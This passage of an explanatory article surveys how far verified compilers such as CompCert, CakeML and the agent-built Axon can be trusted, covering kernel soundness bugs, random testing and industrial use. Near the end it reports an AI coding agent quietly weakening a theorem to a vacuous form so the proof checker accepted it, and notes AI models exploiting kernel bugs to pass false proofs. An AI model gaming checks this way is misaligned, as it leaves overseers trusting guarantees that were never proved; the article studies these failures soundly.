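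With this definition, somebody could have proved correct an optimisation that relied on the result being 0. The developers changed the result to "undefined", which allows any value, so a proof can no longer depend on a particular one.

The definition of `malloc`, the C function that requests memory, is also too optimistic. Programmers usually check whether the request succeeded:

```
int *p = malloc(size);
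if (p == NULL) return ERROR;
```

CompCert's semantics assumes infinite memory, so `malloc` never returns a null pointer. One could therefore prove it correct to delete a program's check for a null result from `malloc`. If memory then ran out, the program would continue with a null pointer. Monniaux and Boulmé know of no CompCert optimisation that does this. CompCertS, a research version, removes the assumption, but this required a large extension to the compiler.

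*Calling conventions*, the rules for passing values between functions, matter when a program uses code from another compiler. CompCert's theorem is about whole programs that begin at `main`, and does not cover calls to its compiled functions from another compiler's code. When a 64-bit register holds a 32-bit number, CompCert's semantics doesn't determine what the upper half contains. Suppose CompCert assumes the upper half is zero, but the other compiler leaves a 1 there. A CompCert-compiled function that receives the number 5 and converts it to 64 bits would leave the register unchanged and get 4,294,967,301. CompCert's manual describes known differences from other compilers' conventions, but this list comes from human analysis.

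The line between what needs a proof and what doesn't can look arbitrary. If a processor instruction or a runtime library does the division, CompCert's proof assumes the result is correct. But if CompCert expands the division into simpler instructions, the expansion needs a proof. Monniaux and Boulmé defend this on the grounds that hardware and established libraries have had much more testing. Even so, several releases of Berkeley SoftFloat, a well-known arithmetic library, have square-root bugs, according to its makers.

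Users can reduce the trusted base by avoiding features that rely on unverified code. In CompCert, these include the options for inline assembly and for passing structures by value. According to *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026), the core of TELEPERM XS strictly avoids CompCert's unproved extensions.

### The kernel, axioms and extraction

CompCert's guarantee also depends on the software that checked the proof and turned the verified functions into a program. A bug in the proof checker's kernel could let it accept a proof of `False`, a statement that is never true. Any other statement follows from `False`, including the correctness of any compiler.

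In Coq, a proof is a program whose type is the statement it proves. The kernel must therefore make sure that every function terminates. Consider this one:

```
loop(n) = loop(n)
```

A recursive function that never terminates returns no result that could contradict its declared return type, so that type could be `False`. Monniaux and Boulmé show that if a user switches off Coq's termination check, such a function proves `False` in a few lines. CompCert leaves the check on, but the check itself has had bugs.

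*Touring the MetaCoq Project* (2021), about an effort to verify Coq's kernel, reports that at least once a year someone finds a proof of `False` that Coq accepts. Coq's official list of critical bugs (copied in Debian's *critical-bugs.md*) includes an estimate of how likely each bug is to occur by accident. Many needed a deliberate construction to trigger. In one, a component for fast calculation treated the names `α` and `__U03b1_` as the same, which made it possible to identify `True` with `False`. Others were easier to trigger, such as a faulty multiplication that made every calculation with one library's large numbers wrong on 32-bit machines.

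Monniaux and Boulmé aren't very worried about such bugs in CompCert's case. For one to do damage, a developer would have to trigger it by mistake, in code that looked harmless to anyone who read it. The bug would also have to let through an optimisation that goes wrong so rarely that tests miss it.

An *axiom* is a statement that a proof assistant accepts without proof. CompCert adds three general ones, such as the rule that every statement is either true or false, and logicians have shown that these three don't lead to a contradiction. But in the 2010s, Coq's developers discovered that an axiom in the library for sets had contradicted the termination check ever since they introduced the library in version 6.1. A typo can also introduce a contradiction. If a developer means to declare a natural number smaller than 10 but types `n < 0`, they have assumed that an impossible number exists, and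 `False` can be proved from that.

CompCert also uses axioms to call unproved OCaml code such as the register allocator. A function in Coq always gives the same result for the same input, so one can prove that f(x) equals f(x) for any f. But an OCaml function can remember earlier calls and return 1 the first time and 2 the second. Verified code that called it twice with the same input could then reach a case the proof had ruled out. CompCert's register allocator does keep a few variables from one call to the next. Monniaux and Boulmé think it unlikely that this could lead to wrong code, though they can't exclude it.

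Finally, Coq's *extraction* removes the proofs from the verified functions and prints the rest as an OCaml program. Coq allows some functions that OCaml's type system can't describe, such as one that returns a number for some inputs and a truth value for others. For these, the extractor inserts `Obj.magic`, which makes OCaml accept a value without checking its type. A mistake in the extractor could therefore produce a program that corrupts memory. CompCert may be the only major project that uses the extractor, so the extractor hasn't had much testing. Still, Monniaux and Boulmé know of no extraction bug that makes CompCert miscompile a program.

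### The case for checking the machine model first

Monniaux and Boulmé found no bugs in the verified parts of CompCert, and none that came from extraction or from the axioms for calling OCaml code. Of the bugs they did find, two were in elaboration, a few were in the semantics of particular processors, and most were in the code that expands and prints assembly instructions. Ordinary testing of every case would probably have caught many of these.

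"The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler" concludes that developers should first check the assembly semantics and calling conventions against real machines. It also criticises academic researchers for paying more attention to removing axioms and the extractor from the trusted base than to the places where the bugs were. Other researchers have written a formal model of the ARM processor in a language called Sail and run it against ARM's own test suite. CompCert can't use this model directly because its own machine model is more abstract, and the Sail model wouldn't cover calling conventions.

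This advice is sound for CompCert, but a count of known bugs is better evidence about some layers than others. An extraction error would probably make the compiler crash or produce bad code for some programs, so years of use would tend to expose it. Use would not expose a false proof unless the theorem failed in practice. Trust in the proof checker's kernel therefore has to rest on the argument that nobody would accidentally trigger a bug that makes it accept a false proof.

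### When a program searches for the proof

Monniaux and Boulmé assume that CompCert's designers would not deliberately write code to trigger a bug in Coq. That is reasonable for researchers who spent years on the proof and wanted the compiler to be correct, but it is less safe for a program that searches for proofs by trying many candidates and keeping whatever the checker accepts. If a compiler contains a mistake, the statement that it is correct has no valid proof, so any proof the search finds must exploit a fault in the checker. A long enough search may find such a proof even if nobody intended it to.

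*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0: a proof command called `apply?` could report success without producing a theorem that had passed the kernel's usual check. At least three benchmark solutions by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model that writes proofs, depended on this bug.

Models have since found faults in the kernel itself. The Collatz conjecture is that you can start with any positive whole number and always reach 1 by repeatedly halving it if it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 if it is odd. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with AI assistance, and Lean's kernel accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, and the developers had a fix within an hour of this report. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explains in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness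 bug #14576* that the kernel had failed to check part of a complicated data type. In a comment that Openwall (2026) quotes, he warned that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

People examined this proof closely because its conclusion was sensational. A false proof that a compiler pass is correct would be easier to miss, because everybody would expect that conclusion.

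CompCert's proof depends on Rocq, which has had similar trouble. CERT.hr's security advisory *CVE-2026-72705* reports that Rocq's termination check missed some indirect recursive calls. The bug made it possible to prove `False` in ordinary code, without axioms or unsafe options, and Rocq's report of the proof's assumptions showed nothing suspicious. Version 9.2.0 fixed the bug.

*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) lists three ways to deal with kernel bugs: keep the kernel small enough for people to check, prove it correct, or check each proof again with an independent program.

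Lean's history supports keeping the kernel small. *Lean4Lean* (2024) notes that nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel. For Lean 4, the developers extended the kernel, largely for speed, with large-number arithmetic, nested data types and a direct way to read the fields of a structure. All three features contributed to the faults that became known in the summer of 2026.

Independent checking means that a false proof has to get past two separately written programs. Lean's main external checker is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. The Collatz proof also passed a version of nanoda that was a week old, but only by exploiting a second, unrelated bug, which Bailey's current version no longer had. In its notes for version 4.34.0, Lean (2026) describes three more routes to `False`, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported after finding them with internal models. Nanoda's record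 on the four is mixed:

| Fault in Lean | Did nanoda accept the false proof? |
|---|---|
| Unchecked part of a nested data type | only an outdated version |
| Equality test whose answer depended on earlier tests | no |
| Faulty test of whether something is a proposition | yes |
| Overflow of a counter used to manage memory | no |

A second checker therefore helps a good deal, but it can share a mistake with the first, and this is more likely if one descends from the other. The checker lean4lean, for example, had the kernel bug behind the Collatz proof. Lean's own description of lean4lean says that it derives from the official kernel and probably has some of the same bugs.

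The two programs must also agree on what statement they are checking. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents built verified checkers for the answers of automatic solvers. The agents' own tests all passed, but an independent reviewer then wrote a symbol that one trusted component split into words differently from the next, and the system certified a spurious query.

Old proofs are easy to recheck after a kernel fix. Rocq rechecks CompCert's whole proof each time somebody builds the compiler from source, so a step that depended on a kernel bug would fail in the first build that used a corrected version of Rocq.

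A proof that the kernel is correct, such as the MetaCoq project's for much of Coq's kernel, is harder to rely on. *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* (2019) points out that a bug in a proof assistant might let it accept a false proof that it has no bugs. Users therefore have to trust some other checker first.

### Thompson's attack and CakeML

Compilers have a similar problem of self-reference. CompCert's proof is about functions in Coq, but people run a binary that an OCaml compiler produced. In 1983 Ken Thompson popularised the "trusting trust" attack, which is in such a binary and leaves no trace in any source code.

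*Debootstrapping without Archeology* (2022) explains why OCaml and similar languages are exposed to it. The OCaml compiler is written in OCaml, so its developers need a working binary of an older version to compile a new one. Suppose an attacker alters that binary so that it does two extra things:

1. When it compiles a certain program, such as the one that checks passwords, it adds a back door.
2. When it compiles the OCaml compiler, it adds both of these alterations to the new binary.

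Each new version of the compiler then inherits the attack from the previous one, even though its source code is clean. An altered OCaml compiler could also detect when it is compiling CompCert and produce a CompCert binary that miscompiles certain programs. CompCert's proof would still be valid, because it doesn't cover the binary.

CakeML's developers avoid this by producing the binary inside the proof assistant HOL4. They first defined their compiler as a mathematical function and proved it correct. Leaving out conditions such as having enough memory, the theorem is:

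```
(1)  for every program P:  compile(P) behaves as P does
```

They then produced a program K, written in CakeML, and proved that it computes the same function:

```
(2)  K computes compile
```

K still has to be translated into machine code. The developers didn't run an existing compiler on it. They had HOL4 work out the value of compile(K) from the definition of the function, one logical step at a time. The result is a theorem that gives the exact machine code B:

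```
(3)  compile(K) = B
```

B behaves as K does, by (1), and K computes `compile`, by (2). Together these give a theorem that B is a working binary of the verified compiler. Paulson notes in *Computational Logic* (2017) that the method works only because HOL4 can handle the compiler's full binary code.

The trusted base no longer contains an extractor or an OCaml compiler. It doesn't contain an assembler or an assembly printer either, because CakeML's theorem extends to the encoded machine code. If CakeML encoded `nand` as `and`, its correctness proof would fail, as long as the processor model was right.

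HOL4 itself must also be trusted. It is written in a dialect of ML, and an altered ML compiler could make HOL4's kernel accept false theorems, including a false version of (3). *Metamath Zero* (2019) points out that CakeML could not solve this problem by compiling HOL4, because it didn't support enough of the language. A simpler kernel in CakeML, called Candle, couldn't handle many of the methods used in the compiler's own proof.

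Moving a kernel to CakeML removes some weaknesses of OCaml. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) mentions that text in OCaml could be changed after it was created, so a program could edit a theorem to state something different from what had been proved.

Rocq's developers are also reducing their dependence on extraction. *Misquoted No More* (2026) describes a verified compiler from Rocq's language to Malfunction, an intermediate language of the OCaml compiler. Users would still have to trust the later stages of the OCaml compiler, and the proof would not cover the parts of CompCert written directly in OCaml.

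Monniaux and Boulmé doubt that generating machine code directly, as CakeML does, is always safer. Extraction adds a lot of code to the trusted base, but many programs test OCaml's code generator every day. A code generator for a few verified projects gets much less use, and its developers have to model instructions and calling conventions themselves, which is where CompCert's developers made mistakes. CakeML's theorem would exclude the printing errors among those mistakes, but not an error like the one with `ra` if the processor model contained it, so CakeML's developers also need to test their model against real hardware.

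## How verified compilers have fared in testing and in use

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years testing C compilers with randomly generated programs. They reported bugs to eleven development teams, and every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others. This was true of CompCert at first, but its miscompilations came from code that the proof did not cover. By early 2011, the researchers had used about six years of processor time to test CompCert, and its development version was the only compiler they tested in which they could no longer find miscompilations.

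### Random programs with one correct result

Their tool, Csmith, writes C programs that can run to tens of thousands of lines. Each program ends by printing a *checksum*, a single number computed from the values of its global variables. The researchers compile the program with several compilers and run the results. If the checksums differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and with three or more compilers, it is usually one that disagrees with the majority.

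The comparison is fair only if the C standard allows a single result for the program. The 1999 standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, and a carelessly generated program would soon run into one. Csmith therefore checks each new piece of code before keeping it. If it has written `p +` and then picks a call to a function that may change `p`, the sum could depend on the order of evaluation, so Csmith discards the call and picks something else.

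Loops need a second check, because the end of a loop can make its beginning unsafe:

```
int x;
int *q = &x;
while (more()) {
    *q = 7;
    q = NULL;
}
```

The assignment through `q` is safe on the first pass through the loop, but `q` is null on the second. After Csmith generates a loop, it analyses the program again and deletes statements from the end of the loop until no such problem remains.

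Other errors depend on values that nobody knows until the program runs, so Csmith builds checks into the program. Instead of adding two integers directly, a program can call a function like this one:

```
int safe_add(int a, int b) {
    if ((b > 0 && a > INT_MAX - b) ||
        (b < 0 && a < INT_MIN - b)) return a;
    return a + b;
}
```

The function checks that the sum fits before adding the numbers, because an addition that overflows is already undefined behaviour. Yang and colleagues found that several libraries for safe arithmetic had undefined behaviour in their checks.

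A majority vote fails if most compilers make the same mistake. The team never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong checksum, though it would have missed an error that all the compilers shared.

### Bugs in GCC and LLVM

Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. In about a third of the GCC and LLVM bugs, the compiler produced wrong code. In the rest it crashed. GCC's developers considered 25 of the bugs serious enough to block a release. The team also recorded where the bugs were:

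| Compiler | Front end | Middle end | Back end | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCC | 0 | 49 | 17 | 13 |
| LLVM | 10 | 75 | 74 | 43 |

The *middle end* contains the optimisations that don't depend on a particular processor. Many of them apply only under some condition, and the most common cause of wrong code was a mistake in checking that condition. For example, LLVM can shorten a test when the constant c1 is less than c2:

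```
(x == c1) || (x < c2)     becomes     x < c2
```

One version of LLVM also shortened `(x == 0) || (x < -3)` to `x < -3`, although 0 is not less than −3. It compared the constants as unsigned numbers, and −3 as an unsigned 32-bit number is 4,294,967,293. When x is 0, the original test is true and the shortened one is false. The developer of a verified compiler would have to prove that the two tests agree for every x whenever the condition for shortening holds, and this proof would fail at x = 0.

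### The same tests on CompCert

The first miscompilation that the team found in CompCert concerned this expression, where `x` is unsigned:

```
-1 <= (1 && x)
```

The right-hand side is either 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true and should evaluate to 1. CompCert 1.6 for the PowerPC returned 0. It had apparently treated the comparison as unsigned, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295. This bug and five similar ones were in the unverified front end. Partly in response, CompCert's main developer extended the verified part to cover these conversions between integer types.

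Two more bugs produced the oversized PowerPC address offsets that the assembler rejected. The team also found a few crashes, but found no case where the verified passes generated wrong code.

Yang and colleagues designed Csmith mainly to find middle-end bugs, yet in CompCert it exposed miscompilations only in the front end. The proof is the most plausible reason. CompCert also had far fewer optimisations that could go wrong than GCC, but simplicity alone doesn't explain the result. TCC, a small compiler that doesn't optimise across statements, was much buggier than GCC or LLVM, and both of those produced some wrong code even with optimisation switched off. Careful programming can't be the whole explanation either, because the CompCert project also wrote the faulty front end.

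### How much a clean run shows

John Regehr, who helped write Csmith, later tested CompCert again because it had gained function inlining, a better register allocator and 64-bit integers. He ran a million random programs through version 2.0 and another million through version 2.1, the second time with a lot of inlining, and found no miscompilations. GCC and Clang, run without optimisation for comparison, did almost as well. GCC miscompiled one program in the first million and none in the second.

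A simple calculation shows how much such a run can establish. If a compiler miscompiles a fraction p of these programs, the probability of seeing no failure among n of them is

```
(1 − p)ⁿ  ≈  e^(−pn)
```

A compiler that fails on three programs in a million has about a 5% chance of compiling a million programs without a failure. A clean run of that length is therefore good evidence that the failure rate is below three in a million. GCC 4.5.0 was clearly worse in the 2011 study, with a rate of about 54 in a million. But LLVM 2.8 had a rate of only about two in a million, so a clean run of a million programs cannot show that CompCert is better than LLVM.

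LLVM had reached this rate through testing. Version 2.4 miscompiled 7.5% of the programs, and over the following releases its developers fixed dozens of bugs that Csmith had exposed. An ordinary compiler can evidently come close to CompCert's record on one kind of test if its developers keep fixing the bugs that test exposes.

A compiler may still have many bugs after a random program generator stops finding them. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) recall that Csmith eventually seemed to have found all the bugs it could in the GCC and LLVM versions of the time, and that other methods then found many more. Every generator has biases that keep it from testing some parts of a compiler. This limitation also applies to tests that find no bugs in CompCert, but CompCert's proof also covers programs that no generator produces.

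Random testing also helped CompCert's developers find failures that the compiler's proof did not rule out. Leroy told Regehr that Csmith had found "a bunch of nasty missing cases" in the new support for 64-bit integers. These cases made the compiler stop with an internal error, which semantic preservation permits.

### Bugs in the release notes

CompCert's changelog lists errors that the random tests missed. Version 3.3 corrected wrong code for unions with several bit-fields. Version 3.7 corrected a rounding error in converting 64-bit integers to 32-bit floating-point numbers on PowerPC and ARM. Version 3.13 corrected two errors involving *variadic* functions, which, like `printf`, take a variable number of arguments. The 2011 version of Csmith could not have found any of these because it didn't generate unions, floating-point numbers or variadic functions.

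One of the variadic errors involved a verified optimisation. When a function ends by calling another, the compiler can release the first function's stack space before the call. But a variadic function keeps track of its arguments in a `va_list`, a structure the second function may still need. Since version 3.13, CompCert has not applied the optimisation to variadic functions. The theorem had not ruled out the error, presumably because CompCert's semantics doesn't fully describe how a `va_list` uses memory.

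Version 3.5 corrected two errors in the machine semantics, one for PowerPC and one for x86. When a PowerPC load or store instruction calculates an address from two registers and the first is register 0, the processor uses zero instead of the register's contents. The semantics had this wrong. The generated code was correct in both cases, but the developers had, in the changelog's words, "proved [it] correct against the wrong specification".

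CompCert 3.0 corrected "wrong register allocation for some calls to function pointers" on ARM and x86, but it is unclear from the changelog whether the compiler had produced wrong code or stopped with an error. The latest release, from February 2026, had only minor fixes. Besides the `switch` error, the release notes for version 3.17 list small errors in compile-time arithmetic and some unsupported ways of addressing volatile variables on 64-bit ARM.

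Comparing the length of this list with GCC's would be misleading, because GCC has many more users to notice and report bugs, and many more optimisations in which bugs can occur. Comparing the parts of CompCert with each other is more informative, since the same people use and test all of them. About 90% of its algorithms now have a proof, yet every miscompilation that Yang and colleagues found came from code without one. This comparison is still imperfect, because programs use some parts far more than others.

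### Proof effort, speed and missing features

The first version of CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq. Leroy, Blazy and colleagues (2016) report in *CompCert* that the totals had reached six person-years and 100,000 lines by 2016. For comparison, Yang and colleagues estimated that each bug they reported had cost less than $1,000 to find, or roughly $325,000 for the whole testing campaign. Six person-years of specialists' work probably costs more, but not vastly more. Yang and colleagues think a bigger obstacle is that few compiler developers know how to write such proofs.

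The difficulty of a proof doesn't always match the difficulty of the code. Leroy once told Regehr that inlining would be very hard to verify because it changes the shape of a program so much. The proof did take some work, but inlining has few special cases, and one well-chosen relation between the program before and after inlining was enough. Leroy found 64-bit integers much more painful. On a 32-bit processor each one occupies a pair of registers, which added new cases everywhere from the semantics of C to the register allocator.

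The verified code is reasonably fast. Leroy and colleagues compared it with GCC's on PowerPC and ARM processors:

| GCC's optimisation level | Speed of CompCert's code |
|---|---|
| none | at least twice as fast |
| 1 | about 10% slower |
| 2 | about 15% slower |
| 3 | about 20% slower |

These figures somewhat overstate CompCert's speed relative to GCC, because the chart published with them used GCC 4.1.2, released in 2007. According to the current CompCert manual, CompCert's code on 64-bit ARM runs at about 90% of the speed of GCC 11's code at optimisation level 1, which the manual calls "decent but not outstanding". Developers who want fast code usually choose level 2 or 3, where the gap is larger. CompCert has no loop optimisations, so it does worst on programs that work with large matrices.

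CompCert accepts almost all of C. The main omission is arrays whose length the program sets at run time. Since version 3.12 it has also accepted `switch` statements that jump into the middle of a loop, but only through an optional, unverified rewriting step. These gaps matter little for safety-critical software, because CompCert supports everything in MISRA-C 2004, a restricted form of C designed for it. Yang and colleagues found it difficult to imagine a verified compiler for C++ because the language's standard is so large.

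### Emergency generators at nuclear power plants

If a nuclear power plant loses its connection to the grid, diesel generators supply electricity to control and cool the reactor. Kästner, Barrho and colleagues (2018) describe in *CompCert* how MTU, a German engine maker, used CompCert to compile software for the unit that controls the generators' engines, which had to satisfy IEC 60880, an international standard for safety software in nuclear plants. Some of them work for MTU or AbsInt and others developed CompCert, so they have an interest in its success, but they give a detailed account of what the proof replaced.

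MTU had used a conventional compiler with optimisation switched off. New bugs in it occasionally appeared, and MTU had to assess each one and sometimes change its code and review checklists. When the supplier stopped supporting a version, MTU could either pay for continued checks or qualify a newer version with a commercial test suite, and both were expensive.

With CompCert, MTU relied on the proof for code generation and optimisation, which is particularly hard to qualify with tests. It used other evidence for the rest:

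| What could go wrong | MTU's evidence |
|---|---|
| Preprocessing | a test suite for the features MTU allows |
| Parsing | a public compiler test suite |
| Undefined behaviour in the source | Astrée, an analyser that can prove there is none |
| Assembling and linking | Valex, AbsInt's tool for comparing the binary with CompCert's code |
| Behaviour of the whole controller | tests in a simulator, then on a real engine |

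Astrée establishes the safety premise of CompCert's theorem. MTU also restricted its programmers to a small part of C, mostly integer arithmetic with no unions or bit-fields, which excludes several features that caused bugs in CompCert. The program passed all its tests, but Kästner and colleagues acknowledge that these tests used a very limited form of C.

The switch reduced the processor's worst-case load by about 28% and the program's worst-case stack use by about 40%. The old compiler had not been optimising, so these figures reflect what MTU gained from being able to turn optimisation on, and are not evidence that CompCert optimises better than its competitors.

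### Aircraft software

Airbus began evaluating CompCert early. *Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software* (Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues, 2012) presents an evaluation. Leroy and colleagues report that a complete Airbus flight-control program became smaller and had better worst-case time bounds when compiled with CompCert.

The proof itself impressed the industry less. In a talk on feedback from aircraft makers, Leroy (2014) advised researchers against telling them that a proof gives stronger guarantees than testing. The reply was "Our avionics software has no known flaws." This is a reasonable position for companies whose testing has worked well. They needed a way to use the proof in certification, where it could save them some of that testing.

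In early 2026, CompCert qualified for use on a new onboard computer for the ATR 42 and 72 regional aircraft. AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026) describes this as the first time that developers of critical avionics software could claim certification credit for their choice of compiler. The credit counts towards DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, and its supplements on formal methods and software tools. AbsInt carried out the qualification with guidance from Airbus, and CompCert's website calls it "a huge effort".

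Aircraft software developers normally have to test the compiled code to show that it meets its detailed requirements and handles abnormal inputs. According to AbsInt, they can now replace some of these tests with formal verification of the source code, because CompCert's proof means the results also hold for the compiled code. AbsInt, which sells both the compiler and a kit for qualifying it, does not say which tests the ATR project could drop.

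## Verified compilers written by AI agents

Specialists spent six person-years on CompCert and its proof. In 2026 several researchers and companies gave this kind of work to AI agents, which are language models that edit files, run programs and act on the results with little supervision. The agents finished in days or weeks. A proof assistant checked the proofs, so people didn't have to read most of them. But agents also wrote many of the definitions and theorem statements, and a proof assistant can't check whether a statement matches what people intended.

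### A proof adapted from a human one

One of these projects covered a single compiler pass. CertiCoq is a compiler for Gallina, the programming language inside Rocq, and much of it has been proved correct. One of its passes translates programs into *administrative normal form* (ANF), in which every intermediate result has a name. For example, f(g(x)) becomes:

```
let a = g(x) in
let b = f(a) in
return b
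```

*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, proved this pass correct in about 96 hours. Paraskevopoulou had earlier started the proof by hand but set it aside as too complex.

Paraskevopoulou told the agent to use the same technique that human experts had used to prove a related pass correct, which had taken them several months. The agent's proof has 7,783 lines, compared with 5,294 for the human one, partly because the agent wrote more verbosely. Paraskevopoulou also chose the order of work, explained some of the reasoning in ordinary language and, near the end, corrected two proof commands by hand.

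The agent's first version of the main theorem was not general enough. The theorem has to hold whatever code follows the compiled fragment, for the same reason that the theorem about the arithmetic compiler had to cover every stack. The agent corrected this after Paraskevopoulou pointed it out.

A later change to a statement was more worrying. CertiCoq's semantics gives each program a limited amount of *fuel*, which it uses up as it runs. A program that runs forever will run out of fuel however much it starts with. The human proof used this fact to cover such programs:

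```
if    the source program runs out when given n units of fuel
then  the compiled program runs out when given m units, for some m ≥ n
```

If the source program runs forever, the first line is true for every n. The compiled program then runs out of arbitrarily large amounts of fuel, so it must run forever too.

For the ANF pass, this statement is false. Under CertiCoq's rules for counting steps, a simple function call takes three steps in the source program and two after compilation. The source program runs out of fuel if it has two units, but the compiled program finishes whenever it has at least two.

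When the agent met this obstacle, it removed the condition m ≥ n and used m = 0 instead of reporting the problem. Every program runs out of fuel if it starts with none, so this part of the theorem became vacuous and Rocq accepted the proof. The change was discovered only during work on the top-level theorem. The agent then explained the problem correctly and produced a counterexample, but couldn't fix it.

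The published theorem therefore covers only programs that terminate. Paraskevopoulou's follow-up post, *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), reports that models later extended the proof to programs that run forever, "not without frustration and limitations".

### Axon and its certificates

Martin Rinard of MIT had Claude Code write an entire compiler, including the definition of its source language. Rinard (2026) reports in *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* that the compiler, Axon, took 34 days. It has 38,188 lines of Lean, of which about 31,000 are theorems and their proofs.

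Axon's source language resembles early Fortran. It has numbers, truth values, one-dimensional arrays, `if` and `while`, but programmers can't define functions. The compiler produces assembly code for 64-bit ARM processors.

In Axon, the agent proved the basic translation correct once, for all programs. The optimisation passes have no such proof, so each pass must produce a certificate every time it runs. A verified checker then either confirms that the new program behaves as the old one did or rejects the optimisation.

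Moving a calculation out of a loop shows how this works. In the following example, t is a temporary variable that the compiler introduced:

```
before                    after
                          t = 5
while (i < n) {           while (i < n) {
    t = 5
    s = s + t                 s = s + t
    i = i + 1                 i = i + 1
}                         }
```

The certificate lists facts that should hold at particular points in the programs. Here it would include two facts about the start of each iteration:

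1. In the new program, t is 5.
2. The variables s, i and n have the same values in both programs.

The checker confirms that both facts hold when the loop begins, and that if they hold at the start of one iteration, they hold at the start of the next. The first fact still holds because nothing in the new loop changes t. The second still holds because both programs add 5 to s and 1 to i. The two loops therefore run for the same number of iterations and end with the same results.

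An early version of this optimisation wrongly assumed that if a loop assigns a constant to a variable, the variable has that value throughout the loop. The assumption is true for loops that assign only one constant to each variable, and the optimisation works on them, but it is false for a loop that contains both `t = 5` and `t = 7`. The optimiser still produced a certificate for the claim that `t` was always 5. The checker rejected it because the claim was false after the second assignment, so the optimiser was safe to use despite the mistake.

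The checker also rejected some correct optimisations. It could handle comparisons with the variable on the left, such as `i < 10`, but moving constants around sometimes produced `10 > i`. The agent had to extend the checker to more general expressions and then repair the checker's proof.

The checker has about 1,000 lines of code and more than 4,500 lines of proof, while the optimisations total only about 1,350 lines. But the checker lets the agent change an optimisation without changing a proof. When Rinard asked the agent to look for improvements in the assembly code, it suggested a new rule for choosing which variables to keep in memory. The rule made some programs up to 1.85 times as fast. The agent implemented it within minutes, and Rinard deployed it without reading the code.

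The certificates take time to check. Axon takes 103 seconds to compile the slowest of Rinard's 24 benchmark programs with optimisation on, and about one second with it off. The optimised programs run about five times as fast as the unoptimised ones, but take on average 2.18 times as long to run as the same programs compiled by GNU Fortran at optimisation level 2.

### Axon's theorems and the definitions behind them

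Axon's two main results have this form:

```
refinement:   if compile(S) = OK(C) and C ⇓ B, then S ⇓ B
totality:     if S is well formed, then compile(S) = OK(C) for some C
```

A behaviour B is whether a program halts normally, divides by zero, reads or writes outside an array, or runs forever. If it halts normally, the final values of its declared variables and arrays must also agree between the source and compiled programs. Axon's source language treats the two kinds of error as ordinary outcomes, so the refinement theorem doesn't need CompCert's premise that S is safe.

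In the totality theorem, a program is *well formed* if its types fit together and it avoids a few errors, such as declaring a variable twice. If the checker rejects an optimisation, the compiler keeps the previous version of the program, so a failed certificate never stops it from producing code.

These are strong theorems, but their guarantees depend on about 200 lines defining the source language and 500 defining the machine. Claude Code wrote both definitions, and Rinard scanned them without a rigorous audit and judged them "broadly plausibly correct". A careful audit would have been feasible, since 700 lines is about a tenth of what someone has to read to understand CompCert's theorem.

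The machine definition leaves out a macOS rule about registers, as one bug showed. Axon's register allocator put values in `x18`, which is an ordinary register on the processor but is reserved by macOS, so a program can't rely on its contents. Testing exposed the error when a program's output differed from that of a reference version.

Rinard points out that a proof could easily miss this. The machine definition describes the hardware, and nothing about the hardware makes `x18` special. The agent added a separate check that stops the compiler from using `x18` and two registers reserved for the linker. Such a check helps only with rules that somebody has thought of, and the theorem still doesn't cover the operating system's conventions.

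A second gap concerns floating-point arithmetic. ARM's fused multiply-add and multiply-subtract instructions round only the final result. Axon's definitions of both the source language and the machine instead round after the multiplication and again after the addition or subtraction. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.11 × 1.11 − 1.23:

| Method | After multiplying | Result |
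|---|---|---|
| Two separate instructions | 1.23 (rounded from 1.2321) | 0 |
| One combined instruction | 1.2321 | 0.0021 |

An optimisation that combines the two instructions therefore passes Axon's checker but can change the result on a real processor. As with subtraction in the arithmetic compiler, the proof succeeds because both definitions contain the same inaccuracy. The difference is usually tiny, and other compilers also combine these instructions, but the theorem is meant to guarantee identical results.

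Axon needed both proof and testing, which found different kinds of error. The proofs found bugs that tests could easily have missed. For example, when a program copied a floating-point variable from memory to a variable in a register, an early version of the compiler produced no code. The proof failed until the agent added the missing case.

Rinard also mentions Radix, which ten agents built in Lean over a weekend. Unlike Axon, Radix has functions, strings and dynamic memory, but it runs programs in an interpreter and produces no machine code.

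### Solidus

Solidus is a planned compiler for *smart contracts*, programs that run on a blockchain and often control large sums of money. The investment firm Paradigm announced the project in *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research*, which mentions a compiler bug that led to a theft of more than $50 million in 2023.

Most smart contracts are written in Solidity. The usual compiler, solc, can translate Solidity into an intermediate language, Yul, and then translate Yul into code for the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM), the simulated computer that runs the contracts. So far, Solidus has a verified compiler only for the step from Yul to EVM code. The project took more than 1,700 hours of agent time, which would cost about $150,000 at standard prices. Paradigm mostly used OpenAI's GPT-5.6, adding other models for the hardest proofs.

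The specification changed along the way. Until the agents were deep into the work, it was unclear exactly what theorem they could prove. A difficult case was a contract that calls another contract, for instance to ask for a price. The agents spent days trying to show that the Yul program and its compiled version behave alike in every state that a detailed model of the outside world could be in. People then suggested a different statement:

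```
for every possible outside world:
    if the same call always gets the same answer,
    then the Yul program and the compiled program behave alike
```

This covers more cases than the original statement, but it was easier to prove because the agents no longer had to reason about how the other contract computed its result.

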